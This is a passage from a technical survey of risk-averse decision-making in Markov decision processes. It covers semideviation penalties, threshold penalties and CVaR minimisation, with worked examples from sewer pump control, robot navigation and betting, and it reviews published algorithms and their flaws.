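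Lowering the weight doesn't fix this, because larger savings bring the problem back. If the steps are multiples of k instead of 20, the same thing happens whenever k is more than 1 divided by the weight. So for every weight there is a decision problem in which every optimal policy deliberately does worse after good luck. This happens because squared costs grow faster than costs, so a weight that is safe for small spills is unsafe for large ones. The order-2 semideviation avoids this by taking the square root at the end. If the average saving rises by d, the order-2 semideviation rises by at most d, so a weight up to 1 is safe at every scale. Baier and colleagues don't analyse that version.

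Let k be the highest expected total saving that any policy can achieve, rounded up. When the first-order semideviation has a weight of at most 1, there is an optimal policy that simply minimises the expected further cost, without regard to risk, once the savings so far reach k.

The proof compares any policy with a copy that switches to this behaviour at k. Runs that never reach k are the same under both. In runs that do reach it, the copy saves at least as much, which raises the average saving by some amount d. No run that was already past k can fall short of the average, so only the other runs count towards the semideviation, and each of their shortfalls grows by at most d. Switching therefore raises the average saving by d and the semideviation penalty by at most κd.

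Baier and colleagues state the theorem for the mean absolute deviation, where the highest safe weight is 1/2. This is equivalent to the limit of 1 for the semideviation, because the absolute deviation is always twice the semideviation. They also show that the limit is tight, using an example in which the process ends at once with probability 1 − p and no savings, and otherwise the policy can go on saving. The semideviation is then exactly (1 − p) times the expected saving under every policy. If κ(1 − p) is above 1, each expected unit saved adds more than one unit of penalty, so the best policy saves as little as possible however well the run is going. The same arithmetic applies to the example with spills of 12 and 0, where the expected saving is 1.2 and the semideviation is 0.9 times that.

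Baier and colleagues note that minimising costs that accumulate without limit is not simply symmetric to their problem, and they leave it to later work. The tank system avoids this difficulty because it has 48 intervals and the spill in each has a maximum. Subtracting each interval's spill from that maximum turns the cost into a non-negative saving, so the theorem applies.

### The price of an exact answer

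The best policy under this criterion may need to be randomised. Suppose that one controller costs 6 or 14 with equal probability, and another costs 10 with probability 0.95 and 30 with probability 0.05. At κ = 1 they score 12 and 11.95. Choosing between them by a fair coin toss before the storm scores 11.86, better than either. Baier and colleagues prove that randomisation can be necessary using an example that puts a weight of 4 on the absolute deviation, eight times the safe limit, but the two controllers here show that it can also help within the limit. Under a variance penalty, such mixing never scores better than the better of the two controllers.

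The policy also needs memory to track the savings so far, up to k. The value of k can be exponentially large compared with the model's description, since a few digits can express a very large number.

Baier and colleagues turn the search for this policy into a quadratic program. Its main unknowns are how often the policy takes each action in each combination of state and savings so far, much as in Mannor and Tsitsiklis's linear program for variance. Each possible total adds another unknown, its distance from the mean. The penalty multiplies the probability of each total by this distance, and this product of two unknowns makes the program quadratic. Fixing the mean in advance would make the distances constant and the program linear, so Mannor and Tsitsiklis's grid over means would also work here.

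Even evaluating a given policy is hard in theory. Baier and colleagues prove that deciding whether the absolute deviation of the total reaches a given value is PP-hard, even for acyclic Markov chains, which involve no choices and never return to an earlier state. PP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some fast randomised program outputs "yes" with probability at least one half exactly when the true answer is yes. The probability can be extremely close to one half in either case, so running the program many times may not reveal the answer. A fast algorithm for a PP-hard problem would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that most researchers believe to be distinct.

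The proof builds on other researchers' result that it is PP-hard to decide whether the total of such a chain exceeds a number t with probability at least one half. Baier and colleagues make two copies of the chain and add a branch to each, which sets the mean to t in one copy and to t + 1/2 in the other. The probability that the total exceeds t can then be calculated from the two absolute deviations, so a fast way to compute the deviations would also solve the hard problem. Computing the variance of a fixed chain does not have this difficulty.

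The hardness result applies to computing the semideviation exactly. An engineer can still estimate the semideviation of a pump controller's cost reasonably well by simulating a few thousand storms, as long as the costly storms aren't too rare.

The exact method is also usable on models of moderate size. Baier and colleagues tried it on two standard test models from computer science: a protocol by which connected computers elect a leader and one by which they reach agreement. They put a weight of 0.4 on the absolute deviation, which corresponds to κ = 0.8. The largest models had about 200,000 states, and finding the optimum took under 200 seconds. They measured only running times and left it to future experiments to check whether the optimal policies are sensibly cautious.

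### Fixing the threshold in advance

Most of these difficulties arise because the mean, which serves as the benchmark for a bad outcome, depends on the policy. Baier and colleagues propose a simpler penalty with a threshold t that the designer fixes from outside. For costs, the criterion is

E[Z] + λ E[max{Z − t, 0}].

Each unit of cost up to t counts once, and each unit above it counts 1 + λ times. A low cost in a mild storm no longer changes the threshold against which severe storms are measured. An extra unit of cost always makes the score worse, so the designer can make λ as large as they like. With t = 14, Steady scores 12 and Gamble scores 11.5 + 1.3λ, so Steady has the better score for every λ above about 0.385.

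With t fixed, dynamic programming works once the state includes the cost so far. The policy never needs to randomise, and it needs to track the cost only until it passes t, because every further unit then counts the same. The running time is polynomial in the size of the model and the numerical value of t, so the method is pseudopolynomial. Evaluating the criterion exactly is still PP-hard, even for a chain without choices.

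Baier and colleagues tested this method on the leader election protocol with three to eight computers and λ = 1.5. The largest model had about 18 million states. With t = 13, the enlarged model had about 240 million states, and the computation took 2,385 seconds. The time grew roughly in proportion to t. The semideviation method had already taken 200 seconds on models about a hundredth the size of the original 18-million-state model.

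The same construction works if the harm above t follows a curve instead of a straight line, so the designer can make very large spills count disproportionately. But someone has to choose t. A sewer utility may have a natural candidate, such as the volume that a treatment plant can absorb. Without one, t is hard to choose because the penalty never applies if t is above every possible cost, and the criterion ranks policies by their average alone if t is below every possible cost. With a fixed threshold, the criterion is also no longer translation equivariant. If the city adds a known charge to every storm, more storms cross the threshold and the ranking of policies can change, unless someone raises t by the same amount.

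### Learning by gradient

Many systems are too large for either exact method. The usual alternative is to describe the decision by a list of adjustable numbers and improve them in small steps, using samples to estimate the gradient, which shows how to change the numbers to lower the score. A single sample gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, meaning one that is right on average, when the score is an average cost, but not when it is the semideviation, because that formula contains the unknown mean.

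Xia and Yu's method for variance, which guesses the mean and then minimises over the guess, doesn't work for upper semideviation. The average excess over a guess y falls as y rises, so minimising over y would push it above every possible cost, where the penalty is zero.

In *Recursive Optimization of Convex Risk Measures*, Kalogerias and Powell (2018) give an algorithm that updates three quantities in parallel with each new batch of data: an estimate of the mean cost, an estimate of the average excess raised to the power p, and the decision itself. Each has its own step size. They prove that the decision converges to the optimum if the cost is convex in the decision.

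The extra layers make learning slow. At order 1, the guaranteed error shrinks like n^(−1/4) after n iterations, so halving it takes 16 times as many iterations. At higher orders the rate is n^(−1/8), and halving the error takes 256 times as many. Both rates improve if the cost is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Actual progress may be faster than these guarantees, but they suggest that order 2, which is more cautious, needs more data than order 1.

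Another obstacle is the corner in max{z, 0} at z = 0, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1. Earlier convergence proofs for this type of algorithm required a smooth function, which excluded the ordinary upper semideviation at order 1. Kalogerias and Powell weaken the requirement enough to include it. They also let a designer replace max{z, 0} with other functions that are convex, never negative and never decreasing, and that never change by more than z does. Like the limit on κ, the last condition stops a lower mean from adding more to the penalty than it takes off the cost.

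The guarantee covers a single decision with a convex cost, such as how much stock to order before the demand is known. The cost of a policy in an MDP is generally not convex in the policy's parameters, so a gradient method may stop at a poor solution.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, apply gradients to sequential problems and compare nine measures of spread. Two of the nine correspond to the criteria discussed here: mean deviation is the absolute deviation, and so equivalent to order 1, and the semi-standard deviation is order 2. In their approach the policy chooses actions at random, with probabilities that depend on its parameters. Write μ for the mean total cost, ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters, and ω for the sum, over all steps of a run, of the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action. For the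 first-order upper semideviation, the gradient is

E[max{Z − μ, 0} ω] − P(Z > μ) ∇μ.

When the policy moves against the gradient, the first term makes the actions taken in high-cost runs less likely. The second term accounts for changes in the mean, because raising the mean reduces every excess above it.

The unknown mean causes two problems in this formula. One is in the second term, which multiplies two quantities estimated from samples. If both estimates come from the same runs, their errors are correlated and the product is wrong on average. Luo and colleagues therefore split each batch of runs in two and estimate one factor from each half.

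The other problem is that μ is inside the function max{Z − μ, 0}. Luo and colleagues replace it with the average of the other runs in the batch. The resulting estimates are generally biased, though the paper describes them as unbiased, because errors in the average don't cancel when they pass through a function with a corner. Suppose a cost is 10, 12 or 14 with equal probability. Its upper semideviation is 2/3, but using one other run in place of μ gives 8/9 on average. The bias shrinks as batches grow, so it matters most when runs require a lot of resources and batches are small.

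In practice, agents learned well with the semideviations but not with variance or semivariance. In the first test, a maze, every move costs 1, except that one square on the shortest route has a random cost with the same average. A slightly longer route avoids it. Variance and semivariance produced such erratic gradients that learning was unstable, while agents trained with any of the other seven measures found the safer route. In a simulated moon landing, Luo and colleagues added large random rewards or penalties to every landing on the right half of the ground. Mean deviation and the semi-standard deviation both led to landings on the left more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 60% for the ordinary standard deviation. The two semideviation measures did less well on a simulated running robot. Across all the tests, the most consistent results came from the gap between CVaR and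 the mean, and from the Gini deviation, which is half the average difference between two independent runs.

These tests show that a semideviation penalty can teach an agent to avoid a noisy region. They are a weak test of safety, because the moon landing and the robot tasks used symmetric noise, for which counting only bad deviations has no advantage over counting both kinds. Batches contained 12 to 50 runs, and a batch of 12 would miss Gamble's bad storm more than half the time. Luo and colleagues also tune the weight for good learning. For a safety application, the weight must be at most 1 for the semi-standard deviation and 1/2 for the mean deviation, or the agent may learn to make good outcomes worse to reduce its penalty.

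## Minimising the CVaR of the total cost

Penalising costs above a fixed threshold is easy, but the designer has to choose the threshold. With CVaR, the designer instead chooses a fraction of cases, such as the worst tenth of storms, and the distribution of costs determines the threshold.

CVaR depends on both how likely the bad cases are and how bad they are. Gamble's CVaR at 10% would fall from 25 to 17.5 if the bad storm came half as often, and rise to 20,005 if that storm cost 40,000 instead of 40. Its VaR would stay the same in both cases. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) presents CVaR's ability to measure losses beyond VaR as one of its main advantages, along with its coherence.

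CVaR is coherent at every level α, so a designer can choose any degree of caution without rewarding deliberate spills. The variance and semideviation penalties can reward such spills when their weights are too high, and each has its own limit.

A cap on CVaR is also a cap on VaR, because the average of the worst cases can't be lower than the mildest of them. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) notes that CVaR is the smallest convex risk measure that is never below VaR. (A risk measure is convex if the risk of a weighted average of two costs is never higher than the same weighted average of their risks.) But the policy with the lowest CVaR need not have the lowest VaR. *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) compares an action that costs 0 or 2 with equal probability and one that always costs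 0.5. At the 50% level, the first has the lower VaR (0 against 0.5) but the higher CVaR (2 against 0.5).

### From a tail average to a minimisation

The average over the worst tenth of storms is awkward to minimise directly, because changing the policy also changes which storms are the worst. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000), avoid this difficulty by writing CVaR as the minimum of a simpler function. Call E[max{Z − s, 0}] the expected overshoot above a threshold s, and let

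h(s) = s + E[max{Z − s, 0}]/α.

If s rises by a small amount ε, the first term rises by ε. The overshoot falls by ε whenever the cost is above s, so the second term falls by ε P(Z > s)/α. The slope of h is therefore 1 − P(Z > s)/α, which is negative while P(Z > s) > α and zero or positive after that. By definition this change happens at the VaR, so h reaches its minimum there.

To check that this minimum equals the average over the worst fraction α of cases, write v for the VaR and p for P(Z > v). The worst fraction consists of all the cases above v, which have probability p, and enough cases at exactly v to supply the remaining α − p. The cost in each of these cases is v plus the overshoot max{Z − v, 0}, which is zero for the cases at v. Their average cost is therefore v + E[max{Z − v, 0}]/α, which is h(v).

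The talk abstract *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes this as splitting the atom of probability at the VaR. For example, only some of Gamble's storms that cost 10 belong to its worst tenth.

The formula also shows that CVaR respects stochastic dominance. If one cost has no more expected overshoot than another at any threshold, its h is no higher at any s, so its CVaR is no higher at any level.

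Rockafellar and Uryasev developed the method for investment portfolios. Minimising h over the decision and s together is a linear program when there is a single decision, a finite list of scenarios, and a cost in each scenario that is linear in the decision. The optimal s is the VaR. But describing a policy for a long process takes more than a short list of numbers, so sequential problems need another method.

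### Carrying the remaining allowance

Bäuerle and Ott begin by exchanging two minimisations. The designer wants the policy with the lowest CVaR, and CVaR is itself a minimum over s. The order of the two doesn't matter, so the lowest CVaR is

min over s of { s + (1/α) × min over policies of E[max{Z − s, 0}] }.

Once s is fixed, the inner problem is to minimise the expected overshoot above a known threshold, as in the fixed-threshold penalty but without the mean cost. It becomes an ordinary MDP if the state includes the remaining allowance r, which starts at s and shrinks by the cost of each step. Write W_t(x, r) for the lowest expected overshoot from step t onwards, in state x with allowance r. For the storm with 48 intervals, the last line is

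W_48(x, r) = max{c_48(x) − r, 0},

and for every earlier step

W_t(x, r) = min over u of E[ W_{t+1}(next state, r − c(x, u)) | x, u ].

The recursion subtracts each step's cost from the allowance instead of adding it directly. It applies a penalty at the end if the total cost has exceeded s.

The final step is to find the s that minimises s + W_0(x_0, s)/α. One backward pass through the table gives W_0 for every starting allowance s. W doesn't depend on α, so the same table gives the best policy for every level of caution.

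Bäuerle and Ott prove that a policy based on the current state and the allowance does as well as any policy that uses the whole history. The policy doesn't need to randomise, because for any given s the expected overshoot of a mixture of policies is the average of their expected overshoots. Including the allowance makes the table larger. With 500 possible values of the allowance, the 3,976 pairs of water levels in the tank system would become about two million combinations.

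The method also works for discounted costs over an infinite horizon. With a discount factor β, an allowance of r today covers r/β of the next step's costs. The allowance therefore changes from r to (r − c)/β, and the recursion multiplies the future overshoot by β. Bäuerle and Ott assume bounded costs. *Controlled Markov Decision Processes with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs* (Uğurlu, 2016) extends the infinite-horizon result to unbounded costs, with a value of s that the designer picks heuristically in advance.

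### Safe after good luck, risky after bad

A two-step example shows how the method works. The first step costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, whatever the operator does. The operator then chooses between a safe action, which costs 5, and a risky one, which costs 0 with probability 0.8 and 12 with probability 0.2. The level is α = 60%.

At the second step, the best action depends on the remaining allowance. With an allowance of 5, the safe action has no overshoot, and the risky one has an expected overshoot of 0.2 × 7 = 1.4. With an allowance of −5, the safe action overshoots by 10, and the risky one overshoots by 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 17 = 7.4 on average. The risky action is better when the allowance is below 3.25, and the safe one is at least as good above that.

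The VaR of any policy is one of the possible totals, so we only need to try s = 0, 5, 10, 12, 15 and 22. The best value is s = 5. The allowance is then 5 after a free first step and −5 after a costly one, so the policy takes the safe option after a free step and the risky option after a costly one. Its CVaR is 5 + (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 7.4)/0.6 = 11.17.

| Action after 0 | Action after 10 | Mean total | CVaR at 60% | Highest total |
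|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 10 | 13.33 | 15 |
| Risky | Risky | 7.4 | 12.33 | 22 |
| Safe | Risky | 8.7 | 11.17 | 22 |
| Risky | Safe | 8.7 | 14.5 | 15 |

If the state doesn't record the first cost, a memoryless policy has to treat both cases alike. The lowest CVaR it can achieve is 12.33, by always taking the risk. The last two policies in the table have the same mean but very different CVaRs, so the CVaR depends heavily on when the operator takes the risk.

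The example also shows why the search over s needs care. The score is 12.33 for every s from 0 to 3.25, drops to 11.17 at s = 5 and then rises again. A search that starts at s = 2 and moves only when a neighbouring value is better would stay there and return the policy that always takes the risk. Bäuerle and Ott warn that the function is in general not convex and that finding the best policy is quite hard in practice. However, the score can't change by more than (1 + α)/α for each unit of s, so a fine enough grid finds the minimum to any desired accuracy.

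### What the gamble means for safety

This controller takes its only risk after a bad start, when many operators would expect a cautious controller to become more careful. After a first cost of 10, the total has already passed the threshold of 5, so every further unit of cost adds one unit of overshoot. Only the average further cost matters, and the risky action has the lower average, 2.4 against 5. Bäuerle and Ott's analysis shows that whenever the allowance is negative, the best policy minimises the expected remaining cost.

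The controller will still not choose a gamble over a certain cost unless the gamble has a lower average cost, because uncertainty alone never reduces the expected overshoot. Minimising the probability of exceeding a threshold is worse in this respect, because it gives no reason to limit further costs once the total has passed the threshold.

The gamble still raises the highest possible total from 15 to 22, and the extra harm falls on runs that have already gone badly. In the sewer system, the pump controller would stop guarding against a larger spill in the storms that had already put the most sewage into the river.

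A lower α can prevent this particular gamble. When α is below 24%, the total of 22 makes up so much of the worst fraction that the best policy takes the safe option after a cost of 10. But lowering α only raises the threshold, and once a run passes the new threshold, the best policy again minimises only the average further cost.

The other remedy is to convert cost into a measure of harm that gives large spills disproportionate weight. If the designer scores a total of 22 as more than 35 units of harm and leaves the other totals unchanged, always playing safe becomes the best policy even at α = 60%. The recursion still works with this change if the state also includes the cost so far.

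CVaR can also be too insensitive to costs below the threshold. At α = 50%, the best policy in the example has a CVaR of 12.4, and only runs with a costly first step contribute to it. If an action that cost 10 were available after a free first step, choosing it instead of the safe action would leave the CVaR at 12.4. The extra spill never lowers the CVaR but doesn't always raise it, so a designer should break ties by choosing the policy with the lower mean cost.

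The policy is optimal when judged from the start. A separate objection is that an operator who recalculated the CVaR after the first step might want to change the plan.

### Five rounds in a casino

Bäuerle and Ott illustrate the effect of α with a favourable betting game. A gambler starts with 5 units and plays five rounds. In each round, she bets any whole number of units up to her current capital, wins that amount with probability 0.8, and otherwise loses it. The cost is the negative of her final capital, plus a constant that keeps all costs non-negative.

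A gambler who cares only about the average bets everything in every round. She has about a 33% chance of winning all five rounds and ending with 160. Otherwise she ends with nothing, so her average final capital is about 52. Bäuerle and Ott computed the best policy for twelve levels of risk and simulated each policy 100,000 times. The table lists their levels, converted to α, and the average final capital in the worst fraction α of runs, where higher is better.

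| α | Best policy for that α | Always bet everything | Never bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.7% | 36.91 | 36.91 | 5 |
| 71.6% | 16.72 | 9.13 | 5 |
| 50.8% | 12.31 | 0 | 5 |
| 25.5% | 7.36 | 0 | 5 |
| 8.0% | 5.36 | 0 | 5 |
| 2.5% | 5 | 0 | 5 |

At α = 87.7%, betting everything is still the best policy. As α falls, the range of outcomes narrows and ruin becomes less likely, until at 2.5% the gambler refuses every bet, although each has an 80% chance of winning. She is then certain to keep her 5 units but gives up an average gain of 47.

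Optimising CVaR at one level may not protect against rarer bad outcomes. The best policy for the worst 50.8% of runs averages 12.31 over those runs but 0 over its worst 8%. A safety requirement about rare disasters therefore needs a correspondingly small α.

After bad luck, the gambler can also behave like the operator in the two-step example. If she has lost so much that even winning every remaining round couldn't bring her above the threshold, only her average final capital matters. Since the bets are favourable, she then stakes everything she has left.

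### Missions without a fixed end

Many robot missions end when the robot reaches its goal, after a number of steps that nobody knows in advance. A fixed horizon may cut the mission short, and discounting gives late costs less weight without a good reason. Carpin, Chow and Pavone, in *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria* (2016), therefore minimise the CVaR of the undiscounted total cost. Bäuerle and Ott's method covers finite-horizon and discounted infinite-horizon problems, although Carpin, Chow and Pavone describe it as limited to a finite horizon. Its main theorems don't cover an undiscounted total with no fixed end.

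Without a fixed end time, a policy might keep the robot wandering for an arbitrarily long time, and the total cost would have no useful bound. Carpin and colleagues prevent this by assuming that every step before the goal has a positive cost and that, whichever action the policy picks in each state, some path of positive probability leads to the goal. If the model has n states, the robot then reaches the goal within n steps with probability at least g, for some g > 0, wherever it starts. The chance that it is still travelling after kn steps is therefore at most (1 − g)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows.

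They can therefore stop the process after d steps and ignore later costs. If no step costs more than K, the lowest CVaR in the shortened problem is below the true value by at most

(nK/(αg)) × (1 − g)^m,

where m is (d + 1)/n rounded down. The designer can make the error as small as desired by increasing d, but the bound may require a very long time-out. For a model with ten states, K = 1, g = 0.01 and α = 5%, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 takes about 12,000 steps. Real errors may be much smaller, since the bound assumes the least favourable path from every block of n steps.

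To solve the shortened problem, Carpin and colleagues add the rounded cost so far and the step number to the state. For a fixed s, the best policy is the solution of a linear program like the one for variance with a fixed mean. They know of no efficient way to find the best s and policy together, so they solve the program for a range of values of s. The solution also gives the whole distribution of the total cost, which helps a designer decide whether a deadline is realistic.

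Their test uses a simulated robot that must cross a map quickly. Fast moves are more likely to fail, and a failed move leaves the robot where it was while time passes. They ran a policy that minimises the average travel time and one that minimises CVaR at 5%, each 1,000 times. The first took 15 time units or more in 61 runs, and the second did so in fewer than 30, though its average was higher. This is a clear reduction in late arrivals, but the count doesn't show how late the robot was, which CVaR is also supposed to limit.

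### A charge at every step

In Bäuerle and Ott's recursion, the only cost comes at the end. This is not a problem for an algorithm that uses a known model and works backwards, but it is for an agent that learns by trial and error. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, point out that such an agent gets no feedback on individual actions until the end, and therefore never gets any in an infinite process.

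Another weakness of the discounted recursion is that an overshoot of zero everywhere satisfies it, because it sets today's expected overshoot to β times tomorrow's and adds nothing. A program that starts with a table of zeros will never change those values. Bäuerle and Ott rule out this false solution by allowing only functions with particular properties, including the correct behaviour for a negative allowance. Muni and colleagues argue that it is unclear how to enforce such a restriction with learned approximations such as neural networks.

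Their solution is to charge the overshoot as it occurs. They work with rewards. In terms of non-negative costs, the charge for a step is the part of its cost that the remaining allowance doesn't cover:

k(r, c) = max{c − r, 0} − max{−r, 0}.

If the allowance covers the whole cost, the charge is zero. If it covers only part, the charge is the rest, and if the allowance is already negative, the charge is the full cost. In the two-step example with s = 5, a first cost of 10 brings a charge of 5. The allowance is then negative, so the second cost of 12 is charged in full. The charges sum to 17, the amount by which the total cost of 22 exceeds s.

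Write V(x, r) for the lowest expected sum of future charges. It satisfies

V(x, r) = min over u of { k(r, c) + β E[ V(next state, (r − c)/β) ] }, where c = c(x, u).

As before, the lowest CVaR is the minimum over s ≥ 0 of s + V(x_0, s)/α. V now stays bounded, whereas the old function grew without limit as the allowance became more negative. Muni and colleagues prove that the new recursion is a contraction, meaning that each pass multiplies the largest difference between any two bounded tables by at most β. Repeated passes therefore converge to the one correct table from any bounded starting table, including a table of zeros.

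The allowance is still a continuous number, so the computer has to round it to a grid. Rounding it consistently up or down gives an upper and a lower bound on the true optimum. If the grid spacing is Δ, each bound on the CVaR is off by at most βΔ/((1 − β)α). This guarantee is weak when α is small and β is close to 1. With β = 0.99 and α = 1%, the error bound is 9,900 times the spacing. For a grid of 5,000 values over the full range of allowances, that is about 400 times the largest step cost, although the discounted total can't exceed 100 times that cost.

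Muni and colleagues also give a learning algorithm for cases where the model is unknown. When the agent takes an action and observes its cost, the algorithm can easily calculate what would have happened to every possible allowance, so it can update the whole grid from one observation. A single training run therefore yields policies for all levels of α. They prove that the algorithm converges if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning steps shrink at a suitable rate.

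They tested both versions on a simulated robot that crosses a grid with craters. Each step costs 1 and entering a crater costs 10. The robot sometimes moves in an unintended direction, so a short route close to craters is risky. They used 5,000 allowance values and ten random seeds, and ran each resulting policy 10,000 times for levels from 1% to 100%.

As α fell, the costliest runs became less costly and the robot entered fewer craters. At small α, both versions had a lower CVaR than a policy that minimises the average cost. The learned policies closely matched those computed from the model, except for α between 50% and 60%, where the robot switches from a short corridor to a longer and safer route. Learning converged within 50,000 training iterations. The upper and lower bounds moved closer together as the grid became finer, which suggests that real rounding errors can be far smaller than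 the guaranteed limit.

These results support the theory on a small problem. The main experiments don't compare the new charge with the old one, so they don't show how much faster an agent learns when it gets feedback at every step. Muni and colleagues tested only problems small enough to solve with a table and leave neural networks to later work. Their criterion also discounts later costs, so a crater late in the journey adds less to the total than one at the start. A designer who considers both equally harmful would need β close to 1, which requires the finest grid.

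## A faster method for CVaR and why it can fail

Tracking the remaining allowance leads to the true minimum of CVaR, but the allowance can take any value in the range of possible totals, and that range grows with the length of the process. A second method replaces the allowance with a number between 0 and 1. It became popular after 2015 as the more practical way to minimise CVaR, but a small counterexample in 2023 showed that it can give the wrong answer.

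### The worst reweighting

The method starts from the dual form of CVaR, its description as the highest expected cost that an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities. Write ξ for the factor that multiplies the probability of an outcome. The factors have to average to 1, so that the new probabilities still add up to 1:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over ξ of E[ξZ], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

To see why, take any number s. Since ξ averages to 1, E[ξZ] = s + E[ξ(Z − s)]. When Z is below s, the product ξ(Z − s) is at most zero. When Z is above s, the product is at most (Z − s)/α. Therefore

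E[ξZ] ≤ s + E[max{Z − s, 0}]/α

for every s. The lowest value of the right-hand side is the CVaR, so no reweighting can produce a higher expected cost than that. One reweighting reaches it. It gives the full factor 1/α to every cost above the VaR, zero to every cost below it, and whatever factor brings the average to 1 to costs exactly at the VaR. At the 10% level, Gamble's ordinary storm costs exactly the VaR and gets a factor of about 0.53.

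### One level for each successor

In a sequential problem, the adversary can reweight one step at a time. Suppose that the first step leads to state x′ with probability p(x′), and that the adversary multiplies this probability by ξ(x′). The factors along a whole run may multiply to at most 1/α, so the later ones may multiply to at most 1/(αξ(x′)). This is the adversary's limit for CVaR at the level αξ(x′). The CVaR of the whole run is therefore

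CVaR_α(Z) = max over ξ of Σ p(x′) ξ(x′) CVaR_{αξ(x′)}(Z | x′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. Pflug and Pichler proved this decomposition for a fixed policy. Each successor gets its own level, and these levels average to α.

The earlier example with a first cost of 0 or 10 shows how it works. At α = 60%, the best policy chooses the safe option after a free first step and the risky one after a costly first step. The worst reweighting multiplies the probability of the costly step by 5/3, from 50% to 83.3%, and that of the free step by 1/3, from 50% to 16.7%. Multiplying α by these factors gives levels of 100% after the costly step and 20% after the free one. At 100%, CVaR is the mean, which is 12.4 for the costly branch. The free branch has a certain cost of 5, so its CVaR is 5 at any level. The weighted sum, 0.833 × 12.4 + 0.167 × 5, is 11.17, the same CVaR as before.

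### Carrying the level

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, turned this decomposition into an algorithm for choosing the policy. They add the current level y to the state. V(x, y) is supposed to be the lowest CVaR at level y of the total discounted cost from state x onwards, and it satisfies

V(x, y) = min over u of { c(x, u) + β max over ξ of Σ p(x′ | x, u) ξ(x′) V(x′, yξ(x′)) }.

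The level starts at α and becomes yξ(x′) after a move to x′. Repeated updates of the table converge from any bounded starting values. If yV(x, y) starts out concave in y, it stays concave, so any local maximum of the inner problem is a global one, and the problem can be solved as a linear program. The method stores V only on a grid of levels and interpolates yV between them. Chow and colleagues make each level a fixed multiple of the one before, so the grid is finest near zero, and they prove that the interpolation error goes to zero as the grid becomes finer.

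Much of the method's appeal came from the small range of its extra number. In the method's main test, 21 levels per state were enough, whereas Muni and colleagues used 5,000 values of the allowance on a different grid problem. A single computation also seemed to give the best policy for every starting level, without Bäuerle and Ott's search over the threshold s.

The dual form gives a second reason to minimise CVaR. Suppose the model's transition probabilities are wrong, but the factors by which they are wrong multiply to at most 1/α along any run. Chow and colleagues prove that the worst expected cost under such errors equals the CVaR at level α. A policy with a low CVaR therefore protects against mistakes in the model as well as bad luck. The limit applies to the run as a whole, so the worst error can't happen at every step.

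They tested this with a simulated robot that crosses a map with 80 obstacles. Each move costs 1, and a collision costs 40 and ends the mission. After computing the policies, they randomly moved obstacles by one cell to imitate errors in the map, and ran each policy 400 times. The policy that minimised the average cost failed more than 120 times. The policy for α = 11% failed 5 times, and its successful routes cost about 4% more.

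### The exchange of minimum and maximum

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, found that the proof by Chow and colleagues wrongly treats the order in which the designer and the adversary choose as irrelevant. In the true problem, the designer fixes a policy and the adversary then picks the worst reweighting of that policy's runs, so the answer is a minimum over policies of a maximum over reweightings. The recursion reverses part of this order, because it looks up the best later action for each level and so picks the action after the adversary has set the level. Choosing second is an advantage, so the reversal can make the reported cost too low but never too high.

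The counterexample by Hau and colleagues uses rewards. Subtracting each reward from 100 turns it into a cost and leaves the example otherwise unchanged. The process starts in state A or state B with equal probability. State B costs 90. In state A the operator chooses between a safe action, which costs 100, and a gamble, which costs 150 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. The CVaR level is α = 50%.

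If the operator plays safe, the total is 100 or 90 with equal probability. The total is 100 throughout the worst half of cases, so the CVaR is 100. If the operator gambles, the total is 150 with probability 0.2, 90 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.3. The worst half averages (0.2 × 150 + 0.3 × 90)/0.5 = 114. The lowest possible CVaR is therefore 100.

If the adversary changes the probability of A from 0.5 to w, the level becomes w in A and 1 − w in B. At level w, the gamble's CVaR is 150 if w is at most 0.4 and 60/w otherwise. The table gives the expected cost of each action in A and the lower of the two, which the recursion uses.

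| Reweighted probability of A | Safe in A | Gamble in A | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.4 | 94 | 114 | 94 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 0.8 | 98 | 78 | 78 |
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Highest value | 100 | 114 | 96 |

The recursion returns 96, but no policy has a CVaR below 100. In terms of the original rewards, it returns 4, while the true optimum is 0.

A finer grid doesn't help. With levels of 0, 50% and 100%, interpolation gives 95. Adding a level at 60% gives 96, and further refinement doesn't change the result. Chow and colleagues call their interpolated value a conservative estimate, but for a cost it is too optimistic.

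The method can also return the wrong policy. The worst level for A is 60%, where the two actions tie. A program that happened to break the tie in favour of the gamble would return a policy with a CVaR of 114 but report it as 96.

In an ordinary two-player game, randomising would close the gap. If the operator gambled one time in ten, the adversary couldn't raise the expected cost above 96 by changing the probability of A alone. But the operator's random choice also affects the cost, so the adversary can change the probabilities of that choice too, and the CVaR of this mixed policy is 101.4. Hau and colleagues note that some deterministic policy is always optimal in their example.

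The error doesn't appear in every problem. In the example with a first cost of 0 or 10, the recursion gives the correct 11.17. Hau and colleagues suggest that researchers missed the flaw because the decomposition works for a fixed policy and fails only when someone uses it to choose a policy.

### Why VaR decomposes

Hau and colleagues prove that a similar method does work for VaR. The VaR is at most z if the total exceeds z with probability at most α. That probability is an average over the possible next states, so the designer can divide the permitted α among them. Let η(x′) be the permitted probability of exceeding z after a move to x′. Then

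VaR_α(Z) = min over η of max over x′ of VaR_{η(x′)}(Z | x′),

where the η(x′) average to at most α.

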